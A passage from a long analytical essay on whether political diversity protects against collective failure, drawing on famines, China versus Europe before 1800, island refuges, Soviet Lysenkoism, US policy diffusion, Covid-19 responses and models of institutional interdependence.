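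### Whether outsiders caused the failure

Foreigners contributed to both disasters. The First World War badly damaged Russian farming, and foreign governments and the ARA supplied the Bolsheviks' opponents in the civil war that followed. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China as relations between the two countries broke down. Aid that repairs damage the donor caused is compensation, so it does not count as a benefit of political diversity.

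Even so, the most destructive decisions were domestic. The Bolsheviks chose to seize grain, and China's own Politburo cut the time for repaying its Soviet debt from sixteen years to five. Chinese exports had also peaked in 1959, before the Soviet advisers left. The Soviet example of collective farming probably mattered more than the debt or the advisers' departure. Two states with closely related political models forced their peasants into collectives, took too much grain and had enormous famines, while the food that reached them in 1921 and 1961 came mostly from countries with a different model. This is fairly good evidence for the insurance claim, though weaker than it looks, because those countries also needed spare grain and a reason to part with it. The United States had plenty of grain in 1961 but kept its embargo on trade with China.

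### Who could help after a worldwide disaster

When a disaster hits every country at once, those that might help others may have no surplus. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia spoiled harvests far away, and *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) credits Russian grain with averting famine in Europe. Russia could help because it had grain to sell, which had little to do with its being an autocracy.

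Research on nuclear winter suggests a similar pattern for a much larger shock. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years, though scientists disagree about how much smoke would rise. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes* (2022), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson applied modelled crop losses to the food production of 38 island nations, which might do better than other countries because the sea keeps them warmer and many are far from likely targets. In the most severe scenario they considered, food production falls by more than nine tenths in the United States, France, Russia and China, despite their very different governments. Five of the island nations could still provide 2,200 calories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Australia could feed tens of millions of people besides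 its own.

They then compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, access to trade, education, political stability and social cohesion. Form of government was not a factor, although some measures, such as the one for social capital, partly reflect political freedom. Australia came first and New Zealand second. The ranking is rough because it gives every factor the same weight, so an island's share of world manufacturing counts as much as its food supply.

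Even New Zealand might not be able to help anyone. It imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only oil refinery, and moves almost all its food by road. Boyd and Wilson therefore disagree with Toby Ord, who thought the country would probably survive with "most of their technology (and institutions) intact". They think that without trade it could return to something like eighteenth-century farming. The people of Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands would have food but little industry, and might survive for generations without being able to send a ship to anyone else.

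Political institutions are still relevant, however. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents and found good government, including democracy and low inequality, linked to resilience in every kind of catastrophe they considered. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more democratic islands ran more effective border controls and had fewer deaths. But the review counted a factor if even one source linked it to resilience, so it does not show how large the effect is. It also lists Cuba, a one-party state, as a country that has coped with little fuel, fertilizer or trade. Cuba learned to do this after its Soviet supplies ended, so its political history made it different in a way that could matter if global industry failed.

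The same review found no country that would be safe from every kind of disaster. Isolation helps protect a country from a pandemic but makes it harder to get spare parts, and a modern electricity grid is more exposed to cyberattacks than an old one that engineers can run by hand. Countries with different locations and economies are therefore a better hedge against worldwide disasters than any one refuge. Political variety adds to this protection only where it changes what countries grow, store, import or know how to repair.

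*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* also ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest as refuges from pandemics. All three are liberal democracies, and so are the other two islands that passed the food test, at least under their constitutions. Three of the five have the same king. If a nuclear war left these five as the only working societies, most of the world's present political variety would be gone, and all the survivors would share any flaw in parliamentary democracy.

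## One empire or many states: China and Europe before 1800

The famines described above were short episodes in single countries, but China and Europe before 1800 give a much longer record of how a unified region and a divided one coped with disaster. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, compared China south of the Great Wall with Europe west of a line from Saint Petersburg to Trieste. The areas are similar in size, at 2.8 and 2.5 million square kilometres. All of China was under one government for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. In Europe, nobody after the Romans held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades, and the number of states rose from 37 in the year 600 to 114 in 1300.

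### Why an empire might be cheap but fragile

Ko and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with the Eurasian steppe, the grassland that runs from Mongolia to the Black Sea. Nomads from the steppe repeatedly invaded China. They had better horses than the Chinese and no cities to defend, so they could always retreat and come back. Even Guangzhou, on China's south coast, is almost as close to the steppe as Vienna is. Western Europe faced a wider range of weaker enemies, with Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars from the east.

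The model treats a continent as a straight line with people spread evenly along it. Each ruler chooses the capital's location and the army's size to maximize tax revenue after paying for the army. An army is strongest at the capital and weakens with the square of the distance from it. The army's cost rises with the square of its strength. Enemies may attack one end of the line or both. A ruler who leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolt.

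For example, suppose an army costs the square of its strength, and loses 1 point of strength a quarter of the way along the continent from its capital and 4 points halfway along. If enemies threaten both ends, two states can each put a capital a quarter of the way in and keep an army of strength 5, which meets an attack at the frontier with strength 4. The two armies together cost 5² + 5² = 50. An empire with its capital in the middle needs an army of strength 8 to meet attacks at either end with strength 4, which costs 64. If enemies threaten only one end, the empire can move its capital to a quarter of the way from that end, where an army of strength 5, costing 25, is enough. The empire can tax the whole continent to pay for it, while a separate frontier state would have to raise the same 25 from half the continent, with a rival behind it.

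A severe threat from one side therefore favours an empire, while moderate threats from several sides favour several states. The researchers tested the first claim on records of Chinese wars and governments from 220 BC to 1839. Each additional nomadic attack per decade went with a rise of 6 to 8 percentage points in the long-run probability that China was unified, and an average decade had about 2.5 attacks. The location of China's capitals also fits the model. Chang'an and Beijing were both close to the northern frontier, and one or the other was the capital for more than 80 percent of the years of unified rule, although most people lived elsewhere.

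The model also predicts that an empire's population would grow faster in peacetime than that of competing states, but fall further when invaders come. An empire has no comparable neighbour to fight, so it needs only enough soldiers to prevent a revolt, and low taxes may prevent one more cheaply than soldiers would. Competing states maintain armies against one another whether or not outsiders threaten them, and these armies also protect more of the continent during an invasion than an empire's army would.

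This last prediction compares an empire facing a severe threat with a divided continent facing milder ones, so some of the empire's fragility comes from having worse enemies. In the model, a divided China would have been less able than a united one to pay for its defence against the steppe.

### Taxes, wars and population

The evidence on taxes is the clearest. The table gives tax revenue per person in grams of silver, as Ko and colleagues report it.

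| | 1700 | 1750 | 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 210.6 | 189.4 | 228.2 |
| England | 91.9 | 109.1 | 172.3 |
| France | 43.5 | 48.7 | 77.6 |
| Spain | 28.6 | 46.2 | 59.0 |
| European average | 52.1 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| China | 10.4 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

In 1750 the average European paid about five times as much silver in taxes as the average Chinese person. Silver may have bought more in China, but taxes were also higher in Europe relative to the cost of bare subsistence, at 27% compared with 6% in China.

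China had fewer wars than Europe, but they were deadlier. Before 1750, five wars in China killed more than five million people each, compared with two in Europe. The Chinese wars included the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century, the Mongol invasions of the thirteenth, and the Manchu conquest of the seventeenth. In each, an empire collapsed or nearly did. In Europe, only the Thirty Years War (1618–1648) killed as many people as the worst Chinese wars.

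China's population fell by roughly 30 million, to 75 million, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest. It may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the following century. Ko and colleagues suspect that such population losses destroyed technology, since much practical knowledge existed only in the heads of the people who died. This might help explain why China lost its early technological lead.

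The timing of the difference supports their theory. The two populations fluctuated to a similar extent before about 400, while empires ruled both regions, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. China's population became more volatile than Europe's only after China had reunited and Europe had not. China was just as close to the steppe in the earlier centuries, so geography alone cannot explain the change. But this comparison rests on estimates for only a few dates, 50 to 200 years apart.

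The Black Death, in the middle of the fourteenth century, was the only collapse that struck the whole of Europe after the fall of Rome. Having many governments did not help, because none of them knew how plague spread. In the formula for collective failure, the plague was a common shock. Division seems to have protected Europeans against the fall of a government, but not against a disease that no government could stop.

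The figures are poor. Ko and colleagues call all data on deaths in premodern wars highly speculative, and note that most victims died of disease or hunger, not in battle. After the Han dynasty fell in the third century, China's official population dropped from more than 50 million to 7 million, but a modern estimate is that 23 million people survived. Many of the missing people were probably alive but uncounted, because the officials who kept the registers had gone. Other errors make China's population look steadier than it was, because estimates for dates a century apart miss several of its sharpest falls.

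China also recovered from every one of these disasters, and it did not need a neighbour with a different political model to restore it. New dynasties rebuilt the land tax and the bureaucracy, and the empire lasted until 1912. Sometimes the invaders did the rebuilding, as the Manchus did after 1644.

### Why Europe never became one empire again

In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Scheidel estimates that Rome ruled more than 80% of Europe's people and that no later power ruled more than about 20%. He examines seven occasions between the sixth and nineteenth centuries when another such empire might have formed, including the conquests of Charlemagne, the Mongol advance, the Habsburgs under Charles V, and Napoleon. He concludes that no small change to history would have made any of these attempts succeed.

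Europe stayed divided partly because power there had fragmented. In *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), a review of Scheidel's book, Mark Koyama explains that landowners controlled the soldiers and the Catholic Church controlled ideas, while kings had little tax revenue. Anyone who wanted to rule the continent would have had to create a tax system from nothing and subdue the nobility, the independent cities and the Church.

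Geography also mattered. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea that mountains and coastlines kept Europe divided. Their simulation split the world into hexagons about a day's walk in radius, each an independent state in 1000 BC. In each of 500 five-year rounds, hexagons with good farmland were more likely to see fighting. The state with more productive land in total was more likely to win and annex the disputed hexagon. Mountains and extreme heat or cold made a stalemate more likely, and hexagons on a state's border could break away.

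The researchers ran this simulation 30 times. They measured unification by adding up the squares of each state's share of a region's land, so a single state scores 1 and five equal states score 0.2. China passed 0.5 around AD 500 and approached 1 by 1500, when Europe was still at about 0.2. When they removed all the physical obstacles, Europe also united, but some centuries after China. When they restored the obstacles and made all farmland equally productive, China again united and Europe did not. The two regions united at the same pace only when the researchers removed both the obstacles and the differences in farmland productivity.

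China is more mountainous than Europe, with 33% of its land above 1,000 metres compared with 6%. But it has a large, fertile plain in the north, close to its other productive plains, and whoever held that plain could usually conquer the rest. Europe's mountains and seas separate several areas of similar strength, such as Spain, Italy, France and Britain.

The simulated states cannot form alliances or plan ahead, and nothing like the Mongol Empire appears. The basic version also produced large states in tropical Africa and Argentina, where there were none, until the researchers adjusted their assumptions about climate and crops. Even so, the simulation gives good reason to think that Europe's division, which nobody designed as insurance, was largely an accident of its landscape. This also means that China and Europe differed in many ways besides their number of states. Nobody has yet worked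 out in similar detail how a permanently divided China would have fared.

### Leaving for another state

Political division can also protect people from their own ruler, because they can leave. Scheidel writes, in a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, that Europe's competing states "offered exit options to minorities, dissidents, and material and human capital". Merchants, for example, could choose among several routes, which pushed tolls down. The option to leave also helped people who stayed, since a ruler who overtaxed or persecuted his subjects risked losing the most useful of them to a rival.

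The economic historian Joel Mokyr has made the fullest case that Europe's political division mattered for science. *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (Mokyr 2017) describes how rulers competed for scholars. In 1666 both Louis XIV of France and John II Casimir of Poland offered posts to Vincenzo Viviani, a Florentine mathematician and former pupil of Galileo. The Grand Duke of Tuscany kept him by making him court mathematician. Scholars in trouble with the censors could print their books abroad or move there, and well-known ones could be welcomed with a pension.

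Rulers could suppress an idea completely only if all of them banned it. Suppose there are ten rulers and each has an 80% chance of banning a book. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten ban it is only about 11%. If they all follow the same religious authority, that chance could be close to 80%. Mokyr notes that the Jesuits would have loved to stop the teaching of Copernican astronomy and of the mathematics of infinitely small quantities, but had no power to do so north of the Alps.

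In China, one court could end a project for the whole country. The Ming dynasty sent large fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century, at great cost and mainly for prestige, and stopped when opinion at court changed. Scheidel calls the voyages "a textbook case of monopolistic decision making". There was no rival Chinese court that might have continued them. The Qing, the last dynasty, also persecuted scholars whose writings it suspected of dissent.

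### Divided politics, shared learning

Mokyr does not think political division was enough by itself. In a VoxEU column, he quotes the manufacturer Matthew Boulton, who told James Watt in 1769 that it was not worth making Watt's steam engine "for three counties only" but well worth making it for the whole world. Writing an astronomy book takes the same effort however many people read it, so scholars whose readers all lived in one small state would have had much less reason to write.

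Europe's scholars had a larger audience because they shared a culture of learning, through a network they called the Republic of Letters. They corresponded across borders, judged one another's work and gave credit to whoever published a discovery first. Scholars therefore kept their reputations when they moved to another country. In Mokyr's view, Europe was unusual in having both rival states and a common intellectual life. China had a common intellectual life but no rival states, and India's rival states did not share one. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) still listed a competitive, open and free market for ideas among four conditions for innovation.

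Political diversity therefore works best as insurance when people can understand and criticize what others are doing. A shared culture can also spread errors. In the late seventeenth century, German chemists proposed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and the theory lasted until Antoine Lavoisier's experiments discredited it about a century later. Scholars abandoned it because they had agreed to settle such disputes by experiment, and no single government controlled that rule.

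Mokyr also thinks that Europe's escape from censorship was partly luck. *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (Bray 2017) quotes his view that "fairly minor rewrites of history" could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas. This is compatible with Scheidel's finding that no small change would have produced a new European empire, because Europe could have kept its many states while all of them enforced the same orthodoxy. A persecuted thinker would then have faced the same censorship in every country.

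### The costs of division

The European system was expensive and violent. Mokyr himself calls its cost enormous, pointing to the French wars of religion and the Thirty Years War, when soldiers destroyed towns and spread disease. In the model of Ko and colleagues, an empire needs no army when no outsider threatens it, but states that compete for territory still do. Europe's higher taxes paid for much of this fighting. Part of what looks like an insurance premium was therefore spent on a danger that the states created for one another.

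Competition among European states also harmed people outside Europe. Mokyr accepts the argument that constant war gave Europeans better weapons and military organization, which they then used to conquer and enslave people on other continents. Scheidel argues that competition among states drove Europeans overseas, and that a surviving Roman Empire would have had little reason to go. Mokyr rejects the view of some historians that plunder was the main source of Europe's wealth, whereas Scheidel thinks his own argument holds however much the colonies contributed. Comparing how well Europe's and China's own populations withstood shocks leaves out the deaths that Europeans caused in the Americas and Africa, which would make the European system's record look far worse if they were counted against it.

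China and Europe are also only two cases, and historians chose them partly because they differ so much. Koyama thinks researchers need to study India and the Middle East in more detail. He mentions classical Greece and medieval Italy as other divided regions that prospered, but their city-states were too small to defend themselves against large neighbours for long. Europe's advantage may have come from having medium-sized states, in which case simply adding more states would not help.

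Koyama co-wrote both of the quantitative papers discussed here and finds Scheidel's argument "fairly persuasive". Yet he says the main weakness of all this work, including Scheidel's, is that nobody can yet say how much political division mattered. It plausibly contributed to many developments, but researchers have not established where it was essential and where it was one cause among several.

### Many states, but how many models?

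We can learn much more from this history about the effects of having many states than about the effects of having many political models. In Ko and colleagues' model, the competing states are identical, and they protect more people than an empire does because they have several capitals and armies. This result does not depend on the states having different constitutions. The states in the hexagon simulation likewise differ only in their land. Most real European states in this period were Christian monarchies with a landed nobility, although some, such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, were republics.

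The evidence about exit is more mixed. The three rulers who competed for Viviani were all Catholic princes who wanted him for similar reasons, so rivalry between similar states can be enough to protect a talented person nobody considers dangerous. Someone whose ideas are forbidden needs a ruler who disagrees with the persecutors, or at least does not care. The Jesuits were weak in much of northern Europe because many governments there had adopted a different form of Christianity. This difference in official belief, which is part of a political model, limited the Jesuits in a way that a larger number of states alone could not have.

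Having many states also made it easier for new political models to appear. European rulers who were too weak to tax by command had to bargain with nobles and towns, and parliaments grew out of that bargaining. Self-governing cities, guilds and public debt also developed in places that no emperor controlled. Scheidel argues that a surviving Roman Empire would have resembled Byzantium, its eastern half, which managed both the economy and the church and adopted none of these institutions. If he is right, having many states gave Europeans more political models to choose from, but these took centuries to develop and depended on rulers who were too weak to prevent them.

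## What societies learn from others that do things differently

Surviving societies can feed a failed one, but political variety might also prevent failures if governments notice what works elsewhere and copy it. For that to happen, some society has to try something different, people abroad have to find out how it went and interpret the results correctly, and a government has to be willing to change course.

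In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that as long as people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living", so that those who favour a way of life can prove its worth in practice. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established custom. But he thought that without those few, life would become "a stagnant pool", because they introduce good new practices and keep the old ones from becoming mechanical. He also thought that people generally first notice their own faults when they meet someone different.

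Mill was writing mainly about individuals, but near the end of the chapter he applied the argument to nations and credited Europe's progress to its "plurality of paths". Europe's nations had always been intolerant of one another, he wrote, but their attempts to force others onto their own road seldom succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good that the others offered. He contrasted Europe with China, which he wrongly believed had stood still for thousands of years. He feared that education, trade and better communications were making Europeans alike too, and that people who live without diversity for a while soon cannot imagine it. If he was right about that, a society's error would become harder to recognize the longer it lasted.

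The best-known political version of the argument comes from US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. A 1925 Oklahoma law required anyone starting an ice-making business to get a licence, which officials could refuse if the area already had enough ice. The Court struck the law down in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Brandeis wrote in dissent that a "single courageous State" may serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic experiments. He was not sure that such licensing would help in the Depression, and thought it might even do more harm than the problem it addressed, but he saw this uncertainty as a reason to let a state find out.

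Critics have pointed out that a large experiment can end many small ones. *Should Ice-making Be a Regulated Utility?*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, objects that Oklahoma's experiment stopped private firms from experimenting.

Mill and Brandeis both assumed that the harm from a failed experiment falls on the experimenters. Mill's individuals act at their own "risk and peril", and Brandeis's state acts "without risk to the rest of the country". This assumption holds less well for whole political systems, because most people under a government did not volunteer for its experiment, and a trial that goes wrong with a virus or a nuclear weapon can harm people everywhere.

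### How much contact is best

Imitation spreads good ideas, but it also makes the imitators alike, so they have little left to learn from one another. The organization theorist James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, showed this with a simulated organization of 50 members. The members start with random opinions about 30 facts, each either true or false, and the organization has an official doctrine that starts with no position on any of them. In every period, members adopt the doctrine's positions with some probability, while the doctrine moves towards the majority view of the members whose opinions are more accurate than its own positions. Nobody observes the facts directly. Eventually all the members agree with the doctrine on everything, including its mistakes.

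Members who accept the doctrine quickly gain at first, since it is usually more accurate than the average member. But the organization can improve the doctrine only by learning from members who disagree with it, and quick learners soon stop disagreeing. The organization ended up with the most knowledge when it revised the doctrine quickly in response to members who were slow to accept it. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. But until everyone agrees, the slow learners supply most of the improvement and the fast learners get most of the benefit, so no member has a good reason to be slow.

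March then let the model's world change, giving each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every period. The organization's knowledge first rose and then fell until it was no better than guessing, because members who all agreed could no longer correct one another. Replacing about 10% of the members with newcomers in each period prevented the decline. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they helped because they knew different things. By the same reasoning, a country whose institutions are worse overall than its neighbours' may still do one thing better, and its neighbours could learn from that.

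In a second model, March looked at competitors trying to finish first. As their number grows, winning depends more on having widely varying results and less on having a good average. The best of several independent projects can therefore beat one well-coordinated project, even if most of them do worse. This favours variety in the search for a vaccine, since everybody can use the best one. But variable results also make a competitor more likely to finish last. Where the worst performer can ruin everyone, as with the control of nuclear weapons, variety in competence is dangerous.

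In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) tested the effect of contact on 144 students in Montpellier. Each student tried to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients in threes, and earned more money for better remedies. The six starting ingredients gave 56 possible combinations. Two of these each unlocked a new ingredient, one at the start of path A and the other at the start of path B. Better combinations along a path unlocked further ingredients, but nobody could get past the third stage without combining the third ingredient from path A with the third from path B.

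The students worked in groups of six and had 72 attempts each. In 12 groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every attempt. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts students saw only their partner's results. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| Share of groups that discovered | Everyone connected | Pairs with occasional visits |
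|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better early on. When one member found a useful new ingredient, another usually adopted it within two attempts, so the whole group soon followed the same path. They found their best remedies after 35 attempts on average, and then had little reason to try the other path, because starting again would have lowered their scores for a while. The pairs were slower, but by the time the visits began, some had followed path A and others path B.

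Despite their isolation, all three pairs took the same path in three of the 12 groups of pairs, so they had nothing to combine. This is about what chance would produce, since three pairs that each choose between two paths at random will all choose the same one a quarter of the time. In two other groups, the pairs took different paths at first, but after the visits the less successful pairs switched to the better path, and the group never reached both third ingredients.

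Derex and Boyd note that the students could copy a combination perfectly at a glance. In reality, small isolated groups lose skills that are hard to learn, so the best arrangement probably lies somewhere between isolation and full contact. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), a later simulation study, also found that intermediate levels of fragmentation worked best. But in an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better. Their players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump to any point on it, so a group that had settled in a poor spot could easily leave.

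Political institutions seem hard to experiment with, because a country that has built its courts, pensions and banks around one arrangement can't briefly try another. There is therefore some value in other countries having already tried a different one. Joel Mokyr's account of Europe before 1800, with its rival states and shared network of scholars, fits this pattern quite well.

### Whether governments copy what works

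The American states should be good at learning from one another, because they share a language, a national press and a constitution. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traces how 602 policies spread among 48 of them from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, it tests whether states were more likely to adopt the policy if unusually many similar states already had, and compares several kinds of similarity. The table converts some of the estimates into odds ratios. A figure of 1.5 means that a state's odds of adopting a policy in a given year are 1.5 times as high when the policy is unusually common among similar states as when it is about as common among them as elsewhere.

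| Kind of similar state | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Similar Republican vote share | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Same party in full control of the state government | No consistent effect | 1.9 |

Until about 2000, the best predictor of whether one US state would adopt another's policy was how close the two states were. Since then, it has been party control. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a policy that begins in California. With the patterns of the 1990s, it spreads mainly through the West. With those of the 2010s, it goes to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and Utah and Arizona become much less likely to adopt it.

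Governments may copy their allies and neighbours and pay little attention to results. The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is some evidence for this. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government paid the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and at least 90% afterwards. States with more Republican voters had a larger share of residents who would benefit, yet they adopted the expansion later or not at all. When Medicaid began in 1966, a state's voting did not predict how soon it joined.

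DellaVigna and Kim also used economists' evaluations to sort some of the policies into effective and ineffective ones. Party control now predicts the spread of both kinds more strongly than it used to.

Copying neighbours is easier to defend than copying allies because neighbours often have similar economies and problems, so a policy that works in one is more likely to work in the other. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) distinguishes learning from competition and from imitation, such as Democratic states following one another on cannabis and Republican states on voter identification. DellaVigna and Kim could not fully separate these causes in the earlier decades. Similar voters might also want similar laws, but when the researchers allowed for voters' opinions and migration between states, the estimated effect of party control barely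 changed. This suggests that the parties themselves drive much of the recent copying.

The objection is strong for the United States since 2000, though it does not show that variety is useless. Partisan copying has kept two sets of policies in use, and researchers can still compare them. But the states within each party increasingly resemble the fully connected students. Policies now spread faster, and the increase is mostly among those that reach 20 states or fewer. A bad idea could therefore reach most of one party's states before anyone has good evidence about it. Cross-party visits of the kind that helped the pairs of students have become rarer.

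### Experiments within one regime

A single government can also run experiments, so in principle a world with only one political model could keep learning. China has experimented on a larger scale than any other country. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Policy Experimentation in China* summarizes research by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang. They used 19,812 government documents to build a database of 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions began between 1980 and 2020.

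Wang and Yang (2025) found that China's policy trials gave too favourable a picture of the policies being tested. The final version of their study, *Policy Experimentation in China*, reports that local politicians put more effort into the trials than anyone could repeat when the policies went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for this when it interpreted the results. The choice of places was also biased, as an earlier version found that more than 80% of the trials took place in localities that were better off than average.

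The choice of trial sites can make a policy look more effective than it would be nationwide. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 10% in rich counties and 2% in poor ones, and the country has equal numbers of both. The average gain across all counties would be 6%, but if 80% of the trial counties are rich, the average gain in the trials would be 8.4%. Extra effort by ambitious officials would raise that figure further.

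This is a milder version of what happened with the false harvest reports of the Great Leap Forward, when local officials also had reason to please the government that was judging them. Foreign governments have no such reason to make a policy look good to Beijing, although they may exaggerate their successes for their own purposes. China's experiments also test policies, not the political model itself. A ministry can compare two ways of paying doctors, but a one-party state is unlikely to let a province hold competitive elections to see whether the province does better.

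### Soviet genetics

The Soviet Union suppressed genetics and later recovered it because scientists elsewhere had kept the knowledge. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected the theory that genes carry inherited traits. He claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings, and that farmers could therefore quickly adapt crops to a harsh climate. This appealed to officials who wanted quick improvements in harvests. The secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko told the Soviet academy of agriculture that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his doctrine. Universities then dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching their subject.

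Geneticists abroad kept working. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick discovered the structure of DNA in Cambridge. American farmers had mostly switched by then to hybrid maize, which breeders produced by crossing inbred lines, a method that Lysenko opposed. In the mid-1950s the Soviet government bought hybrid seed from Roswell Garst, a farmer in Iowa, even though Lysenko was still in favour. Soviet physicists, whom the state needed for its nuclear weapons, gave some geneticists posts in their institutes. Lysenko lost his protection when Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, and Soviet biologists could openly return to genetics, which had advanced a long way abroad.

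If every government had enforced Lysenko's doctrine, the world would have taken much longer to recover. The Soviet geneticists who survived could still have started again, and crops would still have failed to grow as Lysenko predicted. But the geneticists would have had no foreign journals, seeds or textbooks to draw on, and no foreign results to embarrass his supporters.

The case also shows how slowly outside correction can work. The evidence against Lysenko was available abroad from the beginning, but he could dismiss it as "bourgeois" because it came from capitalist countries. Hostility between political systems helped keep genetics alive, since Stalin had no power over American universities, but it also made foreign evidence suspect. Soviet leaders accepted the maize seeds years before they accepted the genetic theory, presumably because anyone could see the maize growing.

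Separate states gave less protection against collective failure when they shared a political model. Lysenko's doctrine spread to much of Eastern Europe and to China, where it contributed to the practice of planting crops far too close together during the Great Leap Forward. But it did not take over in East Germany, where the geneticist Hans Stubbe continued to defend and practise ordinary genetics at his institute in Gatersleben.

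### Covid-19

When Covid-19 spread in 2020, governments responded to it in very different ways, and anyone could look up the results within days. It was hard to draw lessons from these differences, even though they seemed an ideal opportunity to learn.

Sweden kept schools for younger children open and relied largely on voluntary distancing, while Norway and Denmark closed their schools. By the end of 2020, Sweden had recorded roughly ten times as many Covid deaths per person as Norway. Over the next two years the gap narrowed, and several estimates of excess deaths (those above the normal number) for 2020 to 2022 put Sweden among the lowest in Europe. China had very few deaths until it abruptly ended its restrictions in December 2022, when infections swept through a population in which many old people had not been vaccinated recently. The ranking of these policies depended on when they were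 compared.

What countries could learn from each other's COVID-19 policies depended partly on what else differed between them. New Zealand kept the virus out for long periods by closing its borders, which is easier for a remote island. Peru imposed an early and strict lockdown and still had one of the highest death rates in the world, in part because many people had to go out to earn money or buy food. Some countries tested far more than others, so even the death counts were not comparable. The gold standard in the 1930s gave economists a cleaner comparison, because countries left it at different dates.

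Narrow questions were easier to answer. Hong Kong offered its residents both a German-American mRNA vaccine and a Chinese vaccine made from inactivated virus. Researchers there found that two doses of the mRNA vaccine protected older people better than two doses of the Chinese one, while three doses of either gave strong protection against severe illness. Because everyone was in the same city and health system, few other differences could explain the result. The two vaccines existed because different countries had backed different technologies, a benefit of variety that did not require the countries to have different constitutions.

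DellaVigna and Kim followed 76 Covid policies week by week, including mask rules and school closures, and found that party control was an especially strong predictor of which states adopted them. They found no such effect for 28 vaccination policies that states had adopted since 1980. The urgency of the pandemic therefore did not make states better at learning from one another across party lines, even though such learning is most valuable in an emergency.

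### When countries depend on one another's differences

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier argue that in some cases countries cannot all copy the best arrangement, because one country's institutions work well only while another country has different ones. They start from an observation by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote that countries without much freedom could still benefit from discoveries made in freer ones. He cited the Soviet Union's long effort to imitate American technology.

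*Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2017) models a world in which each country decides how much more a successful entrepreneur earns than an unsuccessful one. If incomes are equal, entrepreneurs are protected from bad luck but have no reason to make an extra effort. Large rewards for success bring more effort and more inventions, but also greater inequality and risk. The researchers call these two choices "cuddly" and "cutthroat" capitalism. Inventions in the leading country advance the world's technology, and every other country can gradually adopt them.

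If every country chose equal incomes, the leading country would do better to offer higher rewards for innovation, because its inventions would make the whole world, including itself, grow faster indefinitely. If every country chose high rewards, a country behind the leader could switch to equal incomes and keep the same long-run growth rate, since the leader would still supply new technology. It would become somewhat poorer, but its people would be better insured. Under certain conditions, neither situation is stable, and the world settles into one leader with high rewards and followers with more equal incomes. Followers that start close enough to the leader end up with higher welfare than the leader.

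The researchers set their model's parameters to match the United States and 20 other rich countries between 1970 and 2005. In the model, successful entrepreneurs in the leading country earn almost three times as much as unsuccessful ones, and the country's technology grows by 2.1% a year. The follower countries, where incomes are equal, settle at about 68% of the leader's income. If the leader also chose equal incomes, growth everywhere would fall to about 1.7% a year, and after a century the world's technology would be about 30% less advanced than it would otherwise be.

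A strong labour movement can help a country in this model. Suppose two countries start at the same level, and a social democratic party in one of them makes large rewards politically impossible. The other country then has to take the lead in innovation, and the first enjoys both equality and growth. A government therefore has a reason not to copy the most innovative country, even if it has read that country's results correctly.

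Their main evidence comes from medicines. Other rich countries control drug prices, while the United States long left them mostly to the companies. Since 2022, US law has allowed Medicare, the insurance programme for older people, to negotiate some of them. One comparison found brand-name drugs about 24% cheaper on Canadian pharmacy websites than on American ones. American drug companies spent 21.8% of their sales on research in 2006, compared with 10.4% in Germany and 8.7% in France. But British companies spent 23.1%, despite price controls at home, and the researchers call these figures surprisingly volatile. European companies also sell in the United States, so high American prices reward their research too.

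Acemoglu and colleagues are open about how much they simplify:

- Money is what motivates inventors. They accept that many important inventions came without large rewards, and that more equality could encourage people to take risks.
- Countries are alike at the start. Scandinavia may in fact have chosen redistribution because of its political history or its voters' sense of fairness.
- Countries affect one another only through technology. The model has no trade or international finance.
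- A planner in each country maximizes its people's welfare. Apart from the case of the social democratic party, there is no domestic politics.
- The same country stays in the lead. Without this assumption, other outcomes are possible unless the followers start far enough behind.

They also stress that the inequality in their model is among entrepreneurs. The model does not justify a weak safety net for poor people in the United States.

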